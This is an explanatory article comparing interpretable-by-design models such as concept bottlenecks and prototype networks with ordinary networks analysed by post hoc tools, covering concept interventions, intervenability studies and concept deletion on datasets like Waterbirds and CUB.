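# Are interpretable-by-design models easier to debug and edit than ordinary networks analysed after training?

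## What is being compared, and what counts as success?

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Training produces a large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than handwritten code, so developers can't trace a mistake to a faulty line. Interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to make such models understandable to people, offers two approaches. Developers can build an interpretable-by-design model, whose architecture or training forces its computation into parts that people can read. Or they can train an ordinary network (a dense model, with nearly all its weights non-zero) and study it with post hoc tools, which explain, locate or change the behaviour of a finished model. Researchers using either approach hope to make debugging and editing easier.

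Testing that hope requires a model with a known fault, such as a bird classifier that relies on the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A model has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A network can therefore label most training images correctly from the background alone. This is a spurious correlation, because the background predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter, such as a duck in a bamboo forest.

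A developer who chooses an interpretable-by-design model might train a classifier that predicts from a list of named concepts. She finds that "bamboo" has a large weight towards "landbird" and deletes that concept. If she instead trains an ordinary network, she might draw a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that a post hoc method marks as important to the prediction. The map highlights the lake, and she then has to work out what to do about it.

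### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of fault. Suppose a test set of 1,000 photographs has 480 waterbirds on water, 480 landbirds on land, 20 waterbirds on land and 20 landbirds on water. A classifier that gets 475, 475, 10 and 14 of these right, in that order, has an average accuracy of 97.4%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any of the groups, is only 50%, because it gets 10 of the 20 waterbirds on land right. A classifier that used only the background would average 96% and have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

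Sagawa and colleagues measured a similar gap in a real network. Their ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that the dataset mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds, and correcting these labels changes worst-group scores.

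### The transparent models and their dense rivals

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps a photograph *x* to scores for 112 bird attributes such as wing colour, and *f* uses those scores to predict one of 200 species. The usual post hoc alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the same concepts from the internal activations of a dense network.

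Prototype networks score an image by its similarity to patches learned from training images. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested several models on human users, including the prototype network ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet learns ten patches for each of the 200 species and picks the species with the highest weighted sum of similarities. The natural comparison is with saliency maps of a dense classifier.

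Glass-box models are an interpretable-by-design option for tables of data, such as patient records. They usually add up one curve per feature, so a user can plot the full effect of age or blood pressure on the prediction. The alternative is to train a dense model and then apply SHAP, which divides the model's prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff.

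Both routes have more recent versions for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, and the circuit behind a simple behaviour can be small enough to draw. With a dense transformer, an analyst would instead prune the model to find a circuit, or train a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations of a frozen model into a dictionary of features.

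Other language models have parts meant for editing. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes the Backpack, a model in which every word has a set of fixed "sense vectors". Each prediction comes from a weighted sum of these vectors, so a change to one carries over to every context in which the word appears. The comparable approach for an ordinary dense network is a locate-and-edit method, which finds where the model appears to store an association and rewrites those weights. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, is much larger than the Backpack, with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built it with a concept bottleneck between the transformer and the output layer (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

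In several of these designs, the readable part is a small share of the whole model. The Backpack's sense vectors have 46 million parameters, while the transformer that computes their weights has 124 million. Steerling's concept module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency".

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, blurred the line between the two approaches by adding an interpretable last layer to a network that had already been trained. They freeze the network and, for each concept, gather example images with and without that concept. They fit a linear classifier to the network's internal representations of these images and keep the direction that separates the two sets. They then score every image along these directions and train a sparse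 linear model on the scores. Users can see how much "bamboo" counts towards "landbird" in this last layer and set the weight to zero, but they still can't see how the frozen network arrived at the bamboo score.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, class such models as interpretable-by-design. The label fits the part of the model from the bottleneck onwards but overstates how interpretable the earlier part is. An ordinary concept bottleneck also has an opaque front end, but its developers trained that front end to predict the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid version, which adds a second predictor that works from the frozen network's full representation to make up for concepts missing from the list. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 100 classes, the hybrid scored 68.0%, against 52.0% for the plain version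 and 70.1% for the original network. If the full representation includes the lake, the second predictor can still use it after the lake concept is deleted.

### Four outcomes that come apart

"Debugging" can mean noticing a wrong prediction, such as when a classifier labels a picture of a duck "landbird". It can also mean identifying the cause of a systematic error, in this case the classifier relying on the background. It can mean correcting a single case, for example through a concept intervention, where a user replaces a wrong concept value for one photograph and the model recomputes its answer. Or it can mean a global edit, which changes the model's behaviour on all later photographs.

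Someone can notice every wrong prediction and still miss the cause, because the fault also produces many correct predictions. The classifier labels a duck on a lake correctly, but for the wrong reason. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) planted a fault of this type in a model that rates film reviews. They deleted every negative training example containing the word "movie", and the trained model's accuracy on test sentences with that word fell to 47.5%, about chance. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained it, so an analyst who inspected explanations at random would mostly have seen nothing wrong.

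Finding the cause of an error does not by itself provide a way to correct it. Koh and colleagues note that even when a probe reads a concept accurately from a dense network, it is unclear how to modify the activations to change only that concept. Similarly, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that intervening on one feature in a dense language model often affects several behaviours, or shifts the target behaviour for some inputs but not for similar ones.

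Correcting one case does not change the model. If a user changes "bamboo background" to "absent" for one photograph, the next photograph of a duck in a bamboo forest still goes through the same classifier. This is Enouen and Galhotra's main objection to interventions on single cases, so they delete concepts and retrain instead.

The last outcome can be achieved without interpreting the model. Sagawa and colleagues trained a dense network to minimise its loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, stopped training early, and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. They needed to know in advance which background each training image had, but did not need a saliency map or concept list. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the model's explanation was good, and a study of global edits should include a repair method like this in the comparison.

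### Scores that stand in for success

Most papers on transparent models report proxy scores rather than bugs found or errors fixed. These scores are easier to measure, and researchers assume they track usefulness.

Researchers usually use circuit size as a proxy for the interpretability of sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues found circuits roughly 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in dense models with the same pretraining loss. They also say that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", and they checked three circuits by hand. A smaller circuit should take less time to read, but its size doesn't measure whether an engineer would find the fault in a misbehaving model sooner.

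Ratings of clarity have a worse problem, since an explanation can be both clear and misleading. In user studies by Kim and colleagues, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When shown four predictions with explanations and asked which was correct, participants chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

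Koh and colleagues found that concept accuracy, the share of concepts that a bottleneck predicts correctly, is not enough to predict how well interventions work. Two of their knee X-ray models had similar concept and task accuracy but differed in how much they gained from corrected concepts. They also warn that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still achieve high concept accuracy if the validation images are skewed in the same way as the training images. This warning applies to the bird example. A model can also score well despite leakage, a fault in which concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concept names mean.

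Guide Labs' results for Steerling need the same careful reading. Madsen and colleagues report that, as training compute grew, their models predicted concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through concepts. They conclude that, on those metrics, the models become easier to understand with scale. This is the developer's own account, and the metrics do not measure how many errors were repaired.

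### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives a transparent model and a dense model with post hoc tools the same task and scores both on the same outcome. Both models also need to start with the same fault, which is hard to arrange. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the bottleneck models 48.2% to 49.6%. This is evidence that bottlenecks are better at avoiding the fault, but in a debugging comparison between these models, the standard network would start with more of it. Idahl and colleagues recommend checking that a model adopted a planted fault by comparing its performance on the original data with that of a model trained without the fault.

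The models should otherwise be comparable, but matching them on size is different from matching them on loss. The Backpack, for example, needs 170 million parameters to match the loss of a 124-million-parameter transformer.

Differences in training labels can also account for part of what looks like an effect of architecture. Concept bottlenecks learn from concept annotations that a standard network never sees. When Koh and colleagues gave the standard bird classifier those annotations as an extra training target, its error fell from 17.5% to 16.2%, while the best bottleneck's error was 19.9%.

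Analysts should also have equal time to study each model. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, so a comparison should allow the same time for a dense model. This time should include the search for telling examples. Idahl and colleagues object to studies that show people only cases containing the bug, because choosing those cases takes knowledge that someone debugging in practice lacks.

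The comparison also needs a group that gets no explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, and one of its experiments includes heatmaps that highlight words at random. Trained methods don't always beat random controls. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which random sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some measures of probing and editing. Participants' skill can also affect the results. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) warns that scoring people on repairs mixes the quality of the explanation with their ability to implement the fix. Assigning people to conditions at random would spread that ability evenly.

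Finally, researchers have to check whether a repair makes the model worse elsewhere. In Sagawa and colleagues' study, the repair that raised accuracy on the worst group to 86.0% left average accuracy at 93.2%, about four points below the standard network. Many users would accept that loss, but they can only decide if the study reports it.

A careful study can still mislead if it varies only one factor at a time. In an invented example, 20 analysts work in each of four conditions, and the score is the number who name the background as the cause of the errors. The concept list comes from probes for the dense network and from the model's own scores for the bottleneck model.

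| | Saliency map | Concept list |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 10 | 11 |
| Concept bottleneck | 9 | 17 |

A study that changes only the architecture, and gives everyone saliency maps, finds 10 against 9 and concludes that bottlenecks do not help. A study that changes only the tool, on a dense network, finds 10 against 11 and concludes that concept lists do not help. Neither tests the bottleneck with its concept list, which gives 17. The more tempting design compares that combination with a dense network and saliency maps, and finds 10 against 17. But it would find the same difference if the dense network with a concept list (the top right cell) gave 17 instead of 11, and in that case analysts could do just as well by adding probes to the network they already had.

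## Is a wrong concept easier to correct in a concept bottleneck than in an ordinary network?

Concept interventions are a good first comparison because they test something narrow. A user corrects one wrong concept for one input, and the researcher checks whether the prediction improves. Koh and colleagues (2020) argued that bottlenecks have a special advantage here because a dense network offers no straightforward way to change one concept. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) built a method for changing concepts in dense networks and compared the two kinds of model directly.

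### How a bottleneck takes a correction

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages, *y* = *g*(*h*(*x*)). Here *h* produces the concept scores and *g* turns them into a prediction. (These letters follow Laguna and colleagues. Koh and colleagues call the first stage *g* and the second *f*.)

Suppose a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays gives "bone spur" a score of 0.9, but a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact. She changes the score to 0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The model reruns *g* on the edited scores to produce a new grade, without rerunning *h* or changing any weights. If *g* is linear and gives "bone spur" a weight of 0.5, the correction lowers the predicted grade by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

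Koh and colleagues simulated this process with an oracle, a program that looks up the true value of a concept. Their X-ray model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as joint space narrowing. Correcting two concepts reduced the model's root mean square error, a measure of how far its grades are typically off, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On bird photographs, the oracle had to correct several groups of concepts before accuracy rose much, partly because it chose the groups at random.

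The gains also depended on how Koh and colleagues trained the two stages. In an "independent" bottleneck, *g* learns from the true concept values. In a "sequential" one, it learns from the values that *h* predicts, including the errors, and in a "joint" one, both stages train together. On the X-rays, the independent version did slightly worse than the others before any corrections, but did best once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts. This makes sense because its second stage had trained on true values, the kind the oracle supplies. A bottleneck alone doesn't ensure that corrections help, since a joint model trained with too little weight on predicting concepts correctly became slightly worse after them.

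### Which concepts to correct

An expert has no time to check 112 bird attributes for every photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared rules for choosing which to check first. To halve the classification error on the bird dataset, they had to correct 43 concepts when they picked at random, but 12 when they started with those whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. The advantage was smaller when they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups at random and 7 by uncertainty. If two models were tested with different selection rules, a difference this large could easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture, so a comparison should use the same rule for both.

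But Shin and colleagues found that on SkinCon, a dataset of skin disease images, corrections raised the average error of every bottleneck whose second stage had trained on predicted concepts, whichever selection rule they used. They suspect that the concept list was too limited and that leakage played a part. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models that depend more strictly on their bottleneck gain more from correct interventions and lose more from incorrect ones.

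The bird results also overstate the benefit of correcting concepts. After Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error fell to 0% on the bird dataset but stayed around 29% on SkinCon. Like Koh and colleagues, they had given all birds of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote among the annotations, so a complete set of "true" values nearly identifies the species. Those values can also be wrong for the bird in the photograph. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones, and the model may identify a black tern with white underparts correctly only if it scores them as black. Correcting that score to match the photograph could therefore make the model misidentify the bird.

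Shin and colleagues also found a problem with the common practice of setting attributes to zero when they are hidden in a photograph, as if the bird lacked them. To isolate the effect, they intervened only on images where the model already had every concept right. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

They also generated artificial data to find out when corrections stop working. Corrections brought the error down to zero when the model had all the relevant concepts, but with half of them hidden, the error was still around 13% after every available concept was set to its true value. In a strict bottleneck, the missing information can't reach the prediction, a restriction that a dense network doesn't have.

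### Editing a concept in a dense network

A dense network has no list of concept scores to edit, so a user first needs a probe to read concepts from its activations. Koh and colleagues' linear probes were less accurate than the bottlenecks. On the birds, the probes got 9% of concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. On the X-rays, their root mean square error was 0.68, compared with 0.53.

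Laguna and colleagues go on from reading concepts to changing them. They cut an already trained network at an intermediate layer, so that *h* now stands for the layers before the cut and *g* for the layers after it. The output of *h* is a vector of activations, *z*, instead of a list of named concepts. Their procedure then has three steps:

1. Train a probe *q* to predict the concepts from *z*, using a set of examples with concept labels.
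2. When a user supplies corrected concept values *c*′, search for a new activation *z*′ that is close to *z* but from which the probe reads *c*′.
3. Run the rest of the network on *z*′ to get the new prediction, *g*(*z*′).

For the second step, they look for the *z*′ that minimises

λ · *L*(*q*(*z*′), *c*′) + *d*(*z*, *z*′)

The loss *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the corrected concepts, and *d* is the distance from the original activation. λ sets the weight of *L* relative to *d*. The main experiments used a linear probe, Euclidean distance and λ = 0.8.

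An invented example shows how this works and how it can go wrong. It uses squared error for *L* and squared distance for *d* to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose λ is 2 and the intermediate layer has two neurons, with activation *z* = (0.2, 0). The probe adds them, so its weights are *w* = (1, 1). The probe outputs 0.2, which suggests that the concept is absent. The user says the concept is present, so the target is 1.

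Raising both neurons by the same amount, *t*, increases the probe's reading with the smallest change to the activation. The quantity to minimise is then 2(2*t* − 0.8)² + 2*t*², which is smallest at *t* = 0.32. The edited activation is *z*′ = (0.52, 0.32), and the probe's reading is now 0.84.

Suppose the rest of the network multiplies the two neurons' activations by 1 and −2 and adds the results. Its output was 0.2 before the edit and is 0.52 − 0.64 = −0.12 afterwards. If the concept is supposed to raise the output, the edit has moved the prediction the wrong way, even though the probe's output now matches the user's correction. A very large λ makes this worse by pushing the activation towards (0.6, 0.4) and the output towards −0.2.

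Such a probe could be perfectly accurate. If the second neuron is zero on all the labelled examples, a probe with weights (1, 1) gives the same readings as one with weights (1, 0), so testing accuracy on those examples cannot distinguish them. With weights (1, 0), the same procedure would have changed only the first neuron and raised the output to about 0.73. A probe can therefore decode a concept from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use the concept in the way the probe suggests. A bottleneck avoids this problem because the user edits the number that *g* takes as input.

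Laguna and colleagues' own checks suggest that the danger is real. When they plotted activations from artificial data before and after editing, many edited activations lay outside the range of the originals at λ = 0.4. The main experiments used λ = 0.8. Whether corrections helped also depended on the measure of distance. On a dataset of animal photographs, they improved an ordinary network's predictions with Euclidean distance but made them slightly worse with cosine distance, which compares only the vectors' directions.

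### Measuring and training intervenability

To compare models, Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average prediction loss before a correction minus the average loss after it:

E[ *L*(*g*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) − *L*(*g*(*z*′), *y*) ]

Here *L* is the loss on the final prediction, *y* is the true label, and E is the average over inputs and corrections. For a concept bottleneck, the corrected concept list *c*′ replaces *z*′. Positive intervenability means that corrections help. In the invented example, if the right output is 1, the edit raises the squared loss from 0.64 to about 1.25, so intervenability is about −0.61.

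Laguna and colleagues can also train a network to score well on this measure. They keep *h* and the probe fixed, set a random half of the concepts to their true values, compute the edited activations, and train *g* to predict the right label from them. In the example, this could change the output weights from (1, −2) to (1, 1). The edited activation would then produce 0.84 instead of −0.12, and intervenability would rise to about +0.61. Without corrections, the network's predictions would stay the same for any input where the second neuron is zero.

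### The direct comparison

Laguna and colleagues compare four main models. The first is a dense network that they edit through a probe without retraining it. The second is the same network after fine-tuning for intervenability. The third is a jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM), and the fourth is a post hoc CBM, similar to those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, built on a trained network.

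These arms received different amounts of concept supervision. The CBM had concept labels for the whole training set. The dense networks learned from the final labels alone. Their probes and fine-tuning, like the post hoc CBM, used concept labels only from a smaller validation set, which was a third of the size of the training set for the artificial data and the animal photographs, and an eighth for the chest X-rays.

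The researchers made the corrections automatically, replacing random subsets of concepts with values from the datasets. Some of those values came from other models. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two general image benchmarks, the language model GPT-3 had generated the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, had labelled the images. For the chest X-rays, an automatic labeller had extracted the concepts from radiologists' reports.

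The table gives the outcomes that Laguna and colleagues describe, mostly from plots of performance against the number of corrected concepts. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 animal species with 85 attributes, and CUB is the bird dataset. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert contain chest X-rays.

| Data | Untuned dense network | Fine-tuned dense network | CBM | Post hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, complete concepts | Gains much less than the CBM | About level with the CBM | Large gain | Slightly behind the fine-tuned network |
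| Artificial, incomplete concepts | Ahead of the CBM | Gains more than the untuned network | Behind both dense networks | Corrections hurt |
| AwA2 | Gains | Ahead of the CBM | Large gain | Large gain |
| CUB | Gains | Gains considerably more than the untuned network | Performs very well | Behind the fine-tuned network |
| CIFAR-10 | Gains | Best of the models tested | Not trained | Behind the fine-tuned network |
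| ImageNet | Behind the fine-tuned network | Best of the models tested | Not trained | Behind the fine-tuned network |
| MIMIC-CXR | No gain | Ahead of the CBM | Behind the fine-tuned network | Slight gain, none or harm |
| CheXpert | No gain | Ahead of the CBM | Behind the fine-tuned network | No gain or harm |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments don't include a concept bottleneck model for comparison because their networks were built on Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, and retraining it as a bottleneck would have taken too much compute. These experiments show that the editing method works on a large network, but not that it works better than a bottleneck.

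If the dense network cannot be fine-tuned, a concept bottleneck is usually easier to correct. The clearest cases are the artificial data with complete concepts and the chest X-rays, where editing the untuned network achieved nothing. When the concept list is incomplete, the dense network is easier to correct. In the experiment that showed this, the label depended on 120 concepts but the models' list covered only 30, and the dense network could still use traces of the other 90 in the input, while the bottleneck could not.

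Fine-tuning removes most of the bottleneck's advantage. The most striking result is on chest X-rays, where Laguna and colleagues report that fine-tuned dense networks "are more intervenable than CBMs", even though the CBM had many more concept labels. On the artificial task, the CBM's performance declined when the researchers cut its training data to the size of the validation set. The fine-tuned network still gained from corrections with 0.5% of the original validation set, about 50 labelled examples.

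But some of the fine-tuned network's lead on the X-rays existed before any corrections. Laguna and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Without corrections on MIMIC-CXR, the fine-tuned network reached 0.808, the untuned network 0.789 and the CBM 0.765. The extra data from fine-tuning on the validation examples is unlikely to explain this lead alone, because two other fine-tuning methods used the same examples and concept labels and reached only 0.785 and 0.773, below the untuned network.

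A more serious weakness is the choice of task. The chest X-ray models predicted whether a radiograph showed any finding, and most of their 13 concepts were individual findings such as pneumonia or a fracture. A radiologist who corrects "pneumonia" to "present" already knows that the radiograph shows a finding and doesn't need the model to recompute the answer. Laguna and colleagues justify concept interventions by citing cases where the link between concepts and diagnosis is complicated and may be unknown to the user. Their X-ray experiments test whether editing works on difficult images, but not whether it works in such cases.

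### Is the fine-tuned network still an ordinary one?

The fine-tuning that Laguna and colleagues use to make black boxes intervenable resembles interpretable-by-design training. It needs a list of concepts chosen in advance and examples labelled with them, and it changes the network's weights so that those concepts affect the prediction in the intended way. The main difference is that fine-tuning introduces the concepts only after the network has learned its task.

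There is no sharp boundary between concept bottlenecks and ordinary networks. Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck has a setting for how much the concepts matter in training, and setting it to zero produces the standard network. Fine-tuning for intervenability makes a dense network more like a bottleneck, but it seems fairest to call the result a hybrid, because the full activation *z* still reaches the output layers, including information that the concept list leaves out. Users can influence the prediction through named concepts, but they can't see what else went into it.

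A correction that works after fine-tuning does not show how the original network used the concept. In the invented example, the correction worked after fine-tuning had changed the second output weight from −2 to 1 to suit the probe. An engineer who only wants to fix individual predictions may not care, but one who wants to know whether a deployed network relies on signs of pneumonia has to test the untuned network. On chest X-rays, that test failed. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on the listed findings, but an inaccurate or misdirected probe could produce the same failure.

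The post hoc CBM makes the opposite compromise. Its concept scores are easy to read and edit, but all the information has to pass through them, and correcting them often had no effect or made predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues added a second route from the activations to the output, as in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid version. This slightly improved average performance but did not make corrections more effective.

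### What happens when people make the corrections

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have repeated Laguna and colleagues' comparison. The study closest in aim, *Intervening in Black Box* (2025), approximates a dense network with a concept bottleneck and replaces concepts for whole classes that the model confuses. It therefore doesn't test corrections to single cases.

Most recent studies of concept corrections still take the corrections from dataset labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has an experiment called "Human Intervention" that raises the scores of concepts the labels mark as present. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulates a clinician who knows which concepts are wrong and fixes them all before the model makes a cancer diagnosis. These corrections raised the area under the curve by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for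 lung nodules. The gains vary widely, which is a reason not to expect a typical benefit even from perfect corrections. The paper calls for tests in which radiologists choose and make the corrections themselves.

The choice of datasets limits what we can conclude from these experiments about practical use. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used the CUB bird dataset, where they see no clear practical benefit in correcting a concept. They propose subtracting a black-box model's accuracy from the bottleneck's accuracy after corrections. This measure is closer to the decision a developer faces than the bottleneck's own gain from corrections. But the black-box model gets no corrections, so the bottleneck could score higher even if editing the black-box model would have worked equally well.

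Averages can also hide corrections that make predictions worse. Suppose a model makes two concept errors that cancel out, one adding 2 to the score for "malignant" and the other subtracting 2. If a doctor fixes only one, a correct diagnosis may become wrong. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between the useful gain and the harm that corrections produce. Intervenability is the gain minus the harm, so a model that barely responds to corrections can have the same score as one with large gains and large harms.

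Lai and colleagues compared two ways of training concept-based models on breast ultrasound images, using concept labels from two specialists and a senior reader who settled their disagreements. One method minimised the average loss after corrections, and the other minimised the worst loss. Measured from the same starting predictions, corrections to the worst-case version did less harm, but the loss of benefit was larger than the reduction in harm in all 21 comparisons. Someone who picked the model with the least harmful corrections would have chosen the less helpful one. Both versions were transparent models, so the study does not show how an edited dense network would compare.

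Trials with practising experts are rare and small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one study in which seven participants used interactive concept explanations for prostate MRI, with positive results for understanding, trust and scoring accuracy. Two studies of post hoc heatmap-style explanations for prostate MRI, with ten participants each, had poor results. The review notes that the studies differed in design, so the contrast is only suggestive.

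In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave people sliders for changing a bottleneck's concept scores. Twelve participants with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on seven of them. Seven participants used the sliders, making 93 changes in total, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Participants who made changes were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, but it didn't show the large gains found in the oracle experiments.

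Furby and colleagues also ran a study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model's advice. Some of them used a model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Within one group using that model, players who used sliders to change concept scores chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who left the sliders alone. Players chose whether to intervene, so the more careful ones may have used the sliders more. Across the whole study, the difference between players who used the sliders and those who didn't was not statistically significant. The study did not include a group that edited a dense network.

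In the dermatology study, the participants' changes usually made the concept scores more accurate, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues think that the model and the clinicians gave the concepts different weights. A dermatologist might correct the score for the sign she considers most important and find that the diagnosis hardly changes. The sliders let her change the scores for which signs are present in the image, but not how much each sign counts towards the diagnosis.

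## Does deleting a faulty concept or prototype repair the model?

Changing how much a concept counts towards the prediction takes a global edit, one that applies to every image. When a classifier labels a duck in a bamboo forest "landbird", its score for "bamboo" may be accurate, so the user has no wrong concept score to correct. The fault is in the weight that connects bamboo to landbirds, and correcting individual photographs doesn't change that weight.

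Deleting a faulty concept has helped less in experiments than one might expect, and in some models it made the fault worse. It is the obvious global edit, and in a concept bottleneck it means setting a weight to zero, which takes seconds and needs no new data.

### Setting a concept's weight to zero

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested deletion on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else appears in the picture. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, while the test photographs of tables had no dogs. They tried two edits on their post hoc concept bottleneck. The first, pruning, sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. The second also rescales the remaining positive weights for that class, multiplying each by

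1 + (sum of the deleted weights) / (sum of the remaining weights)

so that the total stays the same as before.

An invented example shows why the rescaling matters. Suppose the class "table" has a weight of 0.6 for the concept "dog", 0.3 for "legs" and 0.1 for "wood". A test photograph shows a wooden table and no dog, so "table" scores 0.4 and loses to another class with 0.7. Deleting "dog" leaves the score at 0.4, because that concept contributed nothing to this photograph's score. Rescaling multiplies the other two weights by 1 + 0.6/0.4 = 2.5, which raises the score to 1.0 and corrects the label. Deletion alone stops the model from predicting "table" because a dog is present, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising tables without dogs.

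Average accuracy over ten scenarios rose from 65.6% to 68.6% with pruning and to 75.0% with rescaling. Fine-tuning the same model on photographs from the test setting brought it to 85.9%. The hybrid version gained less from the edits, reaching 71.3% with rescaling. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute this to its second predictor, which may still contain information about the deleted concept.

In those scenarios, the researchers already knew which concept to delete. They then ran a study with 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, who weren't told which concept was at fault. For each of nine scenarios, a volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. Volunteers deleted 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per scenario. The table gives accuracy on the affected class.

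| Edit | Plain post hoc CBM | Hybrid version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random deletions | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Volunteers' deletions | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Best deletions, chosen one by one on test data | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning on test-setting data | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model on average across the scenarios, but only eight improved it in every scenario. Randomly deleting the same number of concepts from the same list made the model slightly worse, so the improvement depended on which concepts the volunteers chose. Their deletions achieved about 80% of the gain from those that the researchers chose with the help of test data.

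Fine-tuning gained about twice as much as the volunteers did, but it needs examples from the new setting, which a developer may not have. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned the post hoc bottleneck itself, not a dense network, so the study doesn't show whether someone with a dense network and a post hoc tool would have done better or worse. The figures also cover only the affected class, so they would not show whether an edit made the model label too many other things "keyboard".

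### Moving prototypes off the background

A user can delete a prototype that shows bamboo from a prototype network, but further training may produce another. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, which tries to prevent this. When a user rejects a prototype, the method cuts out the region that holds 95% of its activation and stores it as a patch to forget. It then fine-tunes the network with two extra loss terms. For each class, the forgetting loss penalises the strongest response of the class's prototypes to any stored patch. The remembering loss finds the patch with the weakest response among those the user wants to keep and rewards a stronger response to it, so that the network doesn't lose good prototypes.

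Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022), in *But that's not why*, used a similar idea. They call each rejected prototype an "antitype" and add a penalty that pushes the other prototypes away from it. For a prototype at squared distance *d* from an antitype, the penalty is

log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε)) / (−log ε)

where ε is a small constant. The penalty is 1 when the two coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate.

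They tested this on a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, trained on the CUB bird photographs. On average, 206 of the prototypes did not overlap with the bird at all. A program simulated the user, rejecting these prototypes using outlines of each bird. After one round of training, between 38 and 77 prototypes were on the background again, all on different patches from before. It took five rounds and around 350 simulated clicks in total to reduce the number to zero.

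This reduced accuracy from 77.8% to 74.9%, whereas masking the background prototypes and refitting the last layer reduced it only to 77.6%. Neither result shows whether the model was repaired. The test photographs had ordinary backgrounds, which may help to identify a species just as they did in training, so lower accuracy could mean that the network had lost a shortcut or that it had lost useful information about birds. Masking could have had little effect because the masked prototypes were redundant, or because the remaining ones still carried traces of the background. To distinguish between these explanations, Gerstenberger and colleagues would have needed photographs in which the background no longer matched the bird, as in Waterbirds.

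### Turning deleted concepts into training weights

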